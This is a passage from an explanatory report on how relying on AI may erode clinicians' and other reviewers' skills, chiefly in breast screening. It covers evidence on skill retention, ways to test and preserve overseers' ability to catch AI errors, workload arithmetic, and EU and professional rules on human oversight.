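Researchers can avoid the problem of changing patients by having readers judge the same images twice. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months reread 980 chest scans without it. Each reread the scans they had reported before the AI arrived. This design suits the purpose better, but reading for a study differs from reporting in a busy clinic, and three people are too few to represent radiologists in general.

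### Skills that last and skills that fade

Over longer periods, people do forget skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

Some skills fade faster than others, as research on airline pilots shows. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of cockpit automation affects the ability to fly by hand. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation at each step. First, they flew without the autopilot, steering by hand but still following the computer's directions. Next, they lost those directions too and had to work them out from their instruments. In the last step, they also had to keep track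 of where they were and where they should be going.

Pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they did worse at mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

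Casner's results support Bainbridge's worry about operators' knowledge more than her worry about their physical skills. But the results come from a single round of tests, and nobody measured the same pilots before they began to use automation. The pilots' mental skills seemed to depend on how much they kept following the flight in their heads while the automation flew, so a person may be able to slow the loss of these skills without taking over the controls.

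It isn't obvious how this applies to reading mammograms. Moving one's eyes systematically over an image resembles scanning instruments, a skill that lasted, but deciding whether a faint distortion matters is closer to the reasoning that faded. An organisation that can provide only a little practice should probably devote it to difficult judgements rather than to speed or the mechanics of the software.

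### Catching errors while the AI is on

For oversight, the most important question is whether reviewers get worse at correcting an AI that they use every day. The research on it is much thinner. Several studies compare people with and without an AI at one point in time:

- Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and others in which doctors' eyes travelled less far over the bowel wall when an AI was running. The doctors also mistook normal tissue for polyps more often.
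- Budzyń and colleagues cite one by Du-Crow and others in which people detected less on mammograms when they expected an AI to support them.
- Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with an AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong.

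Such experiments can show that an AI changes where people look or what they decide that day. To detect a decline in skill, researchers would have to test whether the same people catch fewer of the AI's errors after a year than in their first month.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), by Henry and East, identifies a possible harm of this kind in the Japanese data. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the examinations without AI but only 0.7% of those with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's team, answers that there were only 47 cancers in all, averaging about 2 cm across. Doctors would be unlikely to miss so many growths of that size because of a few marks on the screen, so differences between the patients seem the more likely cause.

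People's ability to catch errors could decline or improve as they use AI. One of the six skills it draws on, judging cases that are hard for the AI, probably needs regular practice at the task. Another, knowing where a particular AI fails, should improve with use if people learn when it was wrong, as the quiz players did and screening radiologists often do not.

### People who learn with an AI from the start

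The evidence on beginners is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign them to learn with or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

In a trial at Anthropic, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once. Half of the developers had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

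Lenharo reports that the developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The assistant also did not make people reliably faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on the questions about reading code. This matters for oversight because people who review an AI's code have to find and diagnose its errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so the ranking is less certain than the overall result. Still, their explanation makes sense. People without the assistant got more practice at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

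How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they asked the AI for | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Explanations at first, later all of the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeated fixes and checks | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Explanations of concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Code first, then questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

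The people who used the AI to understand the code scored about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, named for the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, calls the trial's participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had less than four years' experience. They were new to Trio, so the trial shows that even experienced programmers can miss out on learning a new tool. It lasted about an hour and tested participants straight afterwards, so it cannot show what happens to someone who spends their first five years at work with an AI.

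There is little firm evidence on how AI affects medical trainees' skills. According to Calafiore, an editorial on the American colonoscopy study warns that AI could hide gaps in trainees' skills until they have to work without it. But *Reply to Henry and East* cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and others which found that trainees who had an AI early in their training did better in later colonoscopies. A trainee whose AI marks a spot on live video must still steer the camera and judge the spot, whereas an assistant that writes the whole program leaves much less to practise. This could explain why the results differ.

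### Ways to keep the skill

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers and clinicians have proposed several solutions, some with indirect evidence.

#### Periods without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. Hospitals would then audit people's results with the AI separately from their results without it.

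The Polish study gives a reason to doubt the simplest version. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of examinations without it. If their skill or attention did decline, frequent days without AI were not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian doctors, who gave up the AI for a whole phase, showed no such drop. Longer blocks without AI may therefore work better than scattered days, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

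When the AI is useful, working without it also means worse care for patients. At the American hospitals, detection changed by about 5 points more where doctors had the AI than where they didn't. Doctors can avoid this by practicing on past cases, which is easy to arrange in breast screening because the images are on file.

Someone also has to make sure that the AI is off. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, some after an explicit warning. The researchers got reliable results only after they switched recruitment platforms and recorded participants' screens. Preventing AI use is harder in an office, where workers can open a chatbot on their phones, than in a hospital that can disable its own software.

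#### An answer before the AI's

Reviewers can practise on every case if the software hides the AI's output until they have recorded their own judgement. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on chest scans, argues that this preserves radiologists' own diagnostic skill, since they cannot "unsee" marks shown from the start. The argument is sensible, but the review pooled results on accuracy and reading time, not on whether radiologists kept their skill over time.

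Showing the AI's marks only after a first reading added about 78 seconds per scan compared with reading without AI, while showing them immediately saved about 11 seconds. Both differences could be due to chance. A larger concern is that people may put less effort into their first answer because they know the AI will follow. In the experiment by Du-Crow and others, merely expecting support lowered detection, which suggests that they might. An organisation could check by comparing reviewers' first answers on ordinary cases with their answers on cases where they know there will be no AI.

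#### Prompt feedback and coaching

The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues tentatively supported feedback. In breast screening, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* describes clinical audits as the primary source of feedback, but audits are slow.

When people practise on past cases with known outcomes, they can learn within seconds whether they were right. In 2021 British researchers gave breast-screening readers an optional set of cases designed to teach them which features do not need a recall. An abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) reports that 409 readers took part, and that the 317 who also sat the regular tests before and after recalled significantly fewer women afterwards. There was no comparison group, and a lower recall rate is good only if readers do not miss more cancers. Still, a single set of cases may change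 the decisions of hundreds of experienced readers.

An AI can also coach learners while leaving the work to them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, a large effect. Unlike the mathematics students, whose AI could help produce the answer, these learners had to produce their own. Trainee radiologists could similarly read a mammogram alone and then have the AI point out what they overlooked.

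### Why routine work cannot test an individual reader

None of these measures is guaranteed to preserve skill, so skill has to be tested. A reader's everyday cases include too few cancers to serve as the test.

Suppose a reader judges 4,560 mammograms a year without AI, and screening finds 7.7 cancers per 1,000 women. The year's work then contains about 35 cancers. If the reader flags 28 of them, the measured sensitivity is 80%. The margin of error for a share *p* of *n* cases is roughly

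1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 35, the margin of error is 0.13. The reader's true sensitivity could be between about 67% and 93%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the reader is excellent or needs retraining.

Spotting a decline is harder still, because both years' figures are uncertain. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points, twice the size of the fall. Measuring one reader's sensitivity to within 5 points would take about 246 cancers, or seven years of this reader's work. *Look how far we have come* puts the usual rate in rich countries at 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women and likewise says that audits can take several years to collect enough data to classify readers. Measured sensitivity is also too high, because it counts only cancers that screening found and leaves out those that every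 reader missed.

A reader's everyday work includes about 4,500 healthy women a year, enough to measure a specificity of 97% to within half a percentage point, so a manager would soon notice if the reader began to raise more false alarms. Together, 20 such readers would also see about 700 cancers a year if they all read different women. That is enough to measure the group's average sensitivity to within 3 percentage points and notice if the whole group was getting worse.

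### Test sets rich in cancers

An organisation can test individuals on cancer cases collected in advance. The UK requires all its breast screening readers to take part in a scheme called PERFORMS. Twice a year, they judge a set of 60 cases that includes many difficult cancers as well as normal and benign cases.

The scheme can show differences between groups of readers. In an abstract from *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016* (2016), Yan Chen compares 59 new readers with 726 more experienced ones on the same cases. The new readers detected 72% of the cancers, and the more experienced readers detected 86%. A unit could use the same comparison to see whether people who trained alongside an AI catch up with experienced readers as earlier newcomers did.

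A test is useful only if it reflects people's ordinary work. Chen and colleagues set out to check this by matching PERFORMS test results with three years of real screening records for 533 readers (*British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, 2018). An earlier regional study had found a strong correlation for cancer detection. By 2023, Chen's group was citing work showing that PERFORMS accurately reflects real-life reading.

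Even so, two sets a year do not measure one person precisely. If a third of the 120 cases were cancers, a reader would see 40 a year, and a score of 80% would be uncertain by about 12 points either way. That is hardly more precise than a year of routine reading, though it takes far fewer cases than the 4,560 read routinely. The scheme also makes comparisons fairer, because everyone judges the same cases, and its results accumulate over the years.

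Readers take the test without AI, so it measures whether they can still read mammograms themselves but not whether they can oversee an AI. However, *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that an AI read ten of these sets, 600 cases in all, as an independent reader, so its errors on them are on record. To test directly whether readers get worse at catching AI errors, a screening service could show them those cases with the AI's output attached, count how often they corrected its errors, and repeat the exercise with similar cases a year later.

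### Planted errors

People who know they are being tested may try harder than usual. Airport security avoids this by testing screeners during their normal shifts. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and screeners who let it through immediately see what they missed.

A hospital could do the same with AI errors. It would add past cases in which the AI was wrong and the outcome is known to a reviewer's ordinary list, along with the AI's original output, and record whether the reviewer corrected the errors. The software would immediately tell the reviewer the answer, then remove the case before anyone could send a letter or book an appointment. The errors should be real, because reviewers might learn to recognise invented ones by their style.

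Success at airports would not guarantee success here, because finding a gun in a bag is a different task from doubting an AI's verdict. The main difficulty is deciding how many errors to plant. Planting one in every 50 cases would give the reader in the example about 90 a year, enough to measure their catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. But if all of these were missed cancers, they would more than triple the number of cancers on the list, and readers might start recalling more women, as may have happened in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. One in 200 would disturb readers less but provide only about 23 errors a year, too few to judge an individual reader. A hospital could pool results across a team, or plant mostly false alarms, which add no cancers to the list but do not test whether readers notice a cancer the AI missed.

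The results would also indicate what help a reviewer needs. Someone who reads well on PERFORMS but accepts planted errors has kept the skill but is not using it when working with the AI. That person would probably gain little from more practice at reading without AI, and might gain more from seeing the errors they accepted.

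## Choosing between keeping skills and relying on complementarity

Practising and testing skills takes working time, so an organisation has to decide which skills are worth that time in each job. The procedure below is one way to decide. It draws on the experiments and screening studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. List what the person in the post would have to do if the AI were unavailable, if it changed or met a new kind of case, and if it were confidently wrong.
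2. For each situation, ask whether the organisation could cope without that person's skill, for example by postponing the work or ordering another test.
3. For whatever remains, use past cases to check that people in this post do better than the alternative. A skill that people have kept but that is worse than the AI's offers no protection.
4. Estimate how long it would take to rebuild the skill. An organisation can afford to be wrong about something people relearn in a week, but not about something that takes five years.

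An organisation should keep and test a skill if a situation calls for it, nothing else covers it, and people are good enough at it to help. Often only a few people need the skill.

### When the AI is unavailable

The best-documented gap in AI breast screening occurs every day, when the AI cannot process some women's examinations. In the study by Warren and colleagues, this happened for 4,354 of 50,000 women (8.7%), all of whom would still need two human readers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues conclude that services must be able to call in a second human reader for such cases and for technical failures.

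A complete outage is easier to handle in screening than in many other jobs, because readers can look at the images later. NHS guidance gives services two weeks to send a woman her result, so a service could wait a few days for the AI to be restored. In a longer outage, a shortage of readers would be a problem before any loss of skill. If a service that screens 45,602 women a year, or about 877 a week, had halved its staff when the AI took over second reading, the remaining readers would have to do twice their usual number of reads.

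A doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy cannot wait for software to restart, so doctors who perform the procedure have to remain able to find growths unaided. They could lose that skill by relying on the software, just as accountants forgot how to do routine tasks while an automated system did them.

### When the AI changes or meets new cases

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran an AI alongside live screening, and it flagged far too many women until they raised its threshold. They noticed the problem by comparing its recall rates with the first readers', which takes no skill at reading mammograms. The target was for the AI to stay within 2 percentage points of the first readers, who recalled 4.7% of women at both London services. After the change, the AI's rate was 6.7% at one service, which met the target, and 10% at the other, which missed it by about 3 points.

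As with human readers, a surge in false alarms is much easier to notice than a rise in missed cancers. Screening finds about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so an AI that began to miss a tenth of them would recall roughly one fewer woman per 1,000, a change that ordinary weekly variation would hide. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points for a single group of women takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or at least 10,000 examinations. Until those results are available, a person who reads the same images independently can still catch some of the cancers the AI misses.

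Buyers can predict some changes in an AI's performance from paperwork. Siemens machines make up 16% of the NHS's mammography equipment but produced only 0.9% of the images used to train the AI that Warren and colleagues studied. Among 35 women with cancer screened on Siemens machines, the arrangement with AI found about two fewer cancers than two human readers did. That difference could be due to chance, but a buyer who had seen the 0.9% figure would have known to test the AI on Siemens machines first. Warren and colleagues also cite a case where an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI's performance.

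Someone therefore has to know which machines and software versions are in use, and rerun the AI on local cases when either changes. That person needs persistence and skill in statistics more than expertise in radiology. They also need to be told about the changes. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that members worry about unannounced or poorly explained updates. It recommends that suppliers tell the clinicians who use their products about every update.

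### When the AI is confidently wrong

Rearranging the work between humans and AI helps least when the AI is confidently wrong, because nothing marks the case as unusual. In the Dutch test of hand-over, for example, the AI confidently cleared a woman whose cancer one of the two original radiologists had spotted.

Checking a random sample afterwards works for common errors but not for rare ones. At the German safety-net study's rate of one cancer in about 7,700 examinations tagged as normal, a sample of 4,560 would more likely than not contain no cancer. To find these cancers in time to help the women, someone has to search the images the AI has cleared, or the service has to offer another test such as MRI.

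How much skill to keep depends on how much harm a confident error does. A company that checks chatbot sentences might accept some wrong verdicts and employ a few expert auditors to estimate how many there are. A screening programme that aims to catch individual missed cancers needs readers who can still search a whole mammogram.

### Skills each arrangement requires

The table applies the procedure to four common ways of dividing the work. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, not the results of a single study.

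| Arrangement | Skills people need | What can fade | Cover in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides with the AI's advice | Judging the cases the AI gets wrong; knowing when to overrule it | Parts of the task where the AI is reliable and people rarely improve on it | The same person, if they still practise unaided |
| The AI is an independent second reader and people arbitrate | For first readers, searching the whole image; for arbitrators, weighing two opinions and comparing earlier images | Very little | First readers, if there are enough of them |
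| The AI hands over uncertain cases | Beating the AI on those cases; for a few auditors, judging the cases it keeps | For most staff, the kinds of case the AI keeps | Only people who still practise on every kind of case |
| The AI decides and people review a sample afterwards | Judging reliably with extra time and evidence; choosing a sample and interpreting it | Speed, and for most staff the task itself | A few reviewers, who would be too slow |

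Individuals need the most skill when the AI advises them, because they have to judge both the case and the AI. Reviewing decisions afterward requires expertise from far fewer people, and evidence can replace some of that expertise. For example, a reviewer who knows the result of a biopsy does not need to be better than the AI at reading the image to check the AI's reading.

An organisation may also combine arrangements. A screening service could use the AI as its second reader and have a separate team review cancers that appear later. The reviewers could then show the arbitrators which correct flags they had dismissed.

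### The case for keeping skills

Professional bodies are the main advocates of this strategy. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, the college and two other UK bodies, one for radiographers and one for medical physicists and engineers, say that AI must "enhance, not replace, clinical expertise".

One reason to keep human skills is that skilled people can take over when the AI fails. This is a practical need, since the AI could not process the images of 8.7% of women. Covering long outages, however, would require employing enough readers to do the work without the AI, which costs much more than keeping a smaller number practised.

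Skilled people may also notice errors that nobody predicted. An organisation can only design around failures it has thought of, but the scientist at Brookhaven recognised impossible results that no checklist covered. People catch fewer errors once they have seen the AI's answer, as the crowd workers in Shi and colleagues' study did, so this argument is strongest for people who judge the case before seeing the AI's output. An organisation that pays for unaided skill but shows everyone the AI's verdict first may waste much of the money.

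The most persuasive argument for keeping reading skills is that future arbitrators will need them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the senior readers who reviewed the AI's extra recalls all had at least five years' experience. The Aberdeen centre routinely paired inexperienced readers with colleagues who had been reading for three years or more. If the AI becomes the second reader, new readers will no longer be paired with an experienced colleague.

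The NHS's screening software lets trainees record opinions on cases that already have a result and excludes those opinions from the outcome, so trainees can practise without taking reads from anyone else. A shortage is more likely to arise after they qualify, because a service that needs half as many readers will hire fewer new ones. Five years later it will have fewer candidates for arbitrator, and it cannot train replacements quickly.

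### The case for relying on complementarity

Vaccaro and colleagues give the basic reason to divide the work differently, which is that if a team cannot beat its better member, one could use that member alone. Jain and colleagues showed with fact-checkers that people can contribute when they handle only the cases the AI is unsure of.

*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* makes a similar case for breast screening. It simulated several arrangements using past mammograms from Victoria, Australia. Using the AI as a second reader, or to filter out high-confidence cases, reduced human reads by 48% to 80.7% and raised sensitivity by 1.9% to 2.5%. But simulated arbitrators may side with the AI more often than real ones do. In the study by Warren and colleagues, real arbitrators dismissed most of the AI's early detections.

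The simulation also included automation bias, which made results worse when several readers judged a case but better when only one did. A likely reason is that second opinions are useful because they are independent, and readers who copy the AI no longer judge independently. A single reader has no colleague's opinion to begin with, and may do better by relying on an accurate AI.

A strong argument for this strategy is that practising skills takes time. Warren and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, a gap forecast to reach 40% by 2028. Radiologists who practise skills that AI has made unnecessary have less time for patients. But AI does not automatically free up time. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census, 56% of radiology departments reported that AI had not affected their workload, and 37% that it had increased it.

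People can also worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them, as clinicians did in four of the seven diagnostic studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. This is a good reason to limit when people may overrule an AI, but a weaker reason to let their skill fade, because they may be needed for the cases the AI cannot process.

It also assumes the organisation knows which team member is better. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of language models with contrasting results. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91% and 30 human experts averaged 72%. In a test based on analysts' real work, including sorting reports and writing up threats, no model did the complex parts acceptably. Newer models may do better, but an organisation should still compare people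 and AI on the work it needs done. Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI help to collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for checking it, reporting it and advising on decisions.

Professions have dropped skills without regret when they no longer needed them. Radiologists, for example, no longer need to practise handling film, because they now read new mammograms on screens. This example doesn't support dropping the skill of reading mammograms without AI, because mammograms that an AI cannot process still arrive every day.

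### The cost of double-reading a tenth

As a worked example, the two centres that Warren and colleagues studied can be treated as one service with 45,602 women. The AI takes over the second read, so people do 45,602 fewer reads. The service then picks a tenth of the women at random and has two people read their images as before, which adds back about 4,560 reads.

The first two columns below use the study's counts, and the last is calculated from them. The calculation uses the researchers' assumption that an arbitration takes as much time as five reads.

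| | Two human readers | AI as second reader | AI, with a tenth double-read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening reads by people | 91,204 | 45,602 | 50,162 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 | 5,100 |
| Total work, in reads | 108,449 | 72,017 | 75,660 |
| Share of work spent on arbitration | 16% | 37% | 34% |
| Readers who could each do 5,000 reads | 18 | 9 | 10 |

Replacing the second reader with AI reduces total work by 34%, and double-reading a tenth of cases uses up a tenth of that saving. If each read takes one minute, the 4,560 extra reads take 76 hours a year, shared among all the readers. The women whose images the AI cannot process would add 8,708 reads to every column.

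The 34% is lower than the savings of 36% and 44% that Warren and colleagues report for the two centres. Their percentages are shares of the time spent on screening reads alone. If the baseline also includes the time people spent on arbitration before the AI was introduced, the saving at both centres falls to about a third. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues included that arbitration and calculated a saving of 32% across five services.

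Arbitrations rise by 53% when the AI takes over, so readers' practice shifts towards disputed cases. That should help them tell cancers from harmless findings, but it gives them less practice at searching images that nobody has marked. Work may also shift from radiographers to senior readers, because radiographers at some services do screening reads but not arbitrations. At those services, the AI would save radiographers time but take up more of the senior readers' time.

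Whether the extra tenth is worth 76 hours depends on how the AI is used. When the AI is an independent second reader, the first reader already works without seeing its output, so everyone gets unaided practice. The 4,560 reads are then probably best used to pair new readers with experienced ones. When readers normally see the AI's marks from the start, the extra tenth could be their only regular practice without it.

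### What halved reading does to the minimum volume

The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires readers to read 5,000 cases a year. At least 4,000 must be screening cases, and the rest may come from women with symptoms. Readers must also be the first reader for 1,500 cases, although a later passage in the same guidance gives 1,000. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's guidance on reading from home tells services to audit whether everyone still reaches 5,000.

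The service in the example has enough reads for 18 people to do 5,000 each with two human readers, but only enough for nine with the AI as second reader. It could keep up to 11 if each did 4,000 screening reads and another 1,000 on women with symptoms. Readers would easily meet the rule on first reads, since nearly every human read would be one.

If the service kept all 18 readers, each would do about 2,530 screening reads a year, far below the NHS minimum but enough to meet the minimum in some other countries. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) gives minimums from 480 in the US to 5,000 in Europe. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* reports that most Canadian provinces require 1,000, and that studies find the biggest effect on accuracy at a minimum of 3,000. At 3,000 reads each, the service could keep 15 readers.

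Such a wide range suggests that nobody has established how much reading a person needs to do. People who read more may also be better for other reasons, such as having chosen to specialise. The NHS could therefore reasonably test a lower minimum for services that use AI, if it tracked readers' scores on its regular test sets. Lowering the minimum without tracking scores would save posts but might reduce accuracy. Leaving it at 5,000 would push services to shrink their teams, which would leave them with less cover for outages and fewer future arbitrators.

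### What the law and professional guidance require

The EU's AI Act will require competent people to oversee high-risk AI (Article 26) and systems that those people can oversee (Article 14). EU law does not apply to English screening services.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* gives medical devices as an example of such products.

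Many existing systems will have longer to comply. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Under the 2026 regulation, organisations must still support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. That power does not extend to Article 26, so hospitals will still have to assign competent overseers.

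Neither article names the skills an overseer needs, sets a minimum amount of practice or requires a test of how well overseers catch the AI's errors. In the European Commission's text, Article 14 is most specific about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The article does not require these people to be good at recognising faces.

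Article 26 also requires organisations to monitor their AI, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take up to three years to appear, so a hospital that wants to learn from its overseers' mistakes should keep the logs for longer. The guidelines that the Commission is due to issue on both articles could define competence more precisely.

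The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college's council approved in 2026, defines a qualified user of imaging AI as someone who can both interpret the images without the AI and assess whether its output is valid. This definition rules out training reviewers who never learn to read images themselves. The document also suggests that practices monitor how often users override the AI, to find people who need more training. The override rate alone cannot identify them, because it does not distinguish overrides that correct the AI's errors from those that replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

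The college describes the document as educational, not as a legal standard. It recommends training in each AI product but sets no minimum score for catching the product's errors. The Royal College of Radiologists wants health services to address AI's effects on training before introducing AI, but its position paper does not list the skills readers should keep. In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* requires radiologists to take part in external tests, audits and reviews of interval cancers. A service could add a set of known AI errors to those tests without a change in the law.
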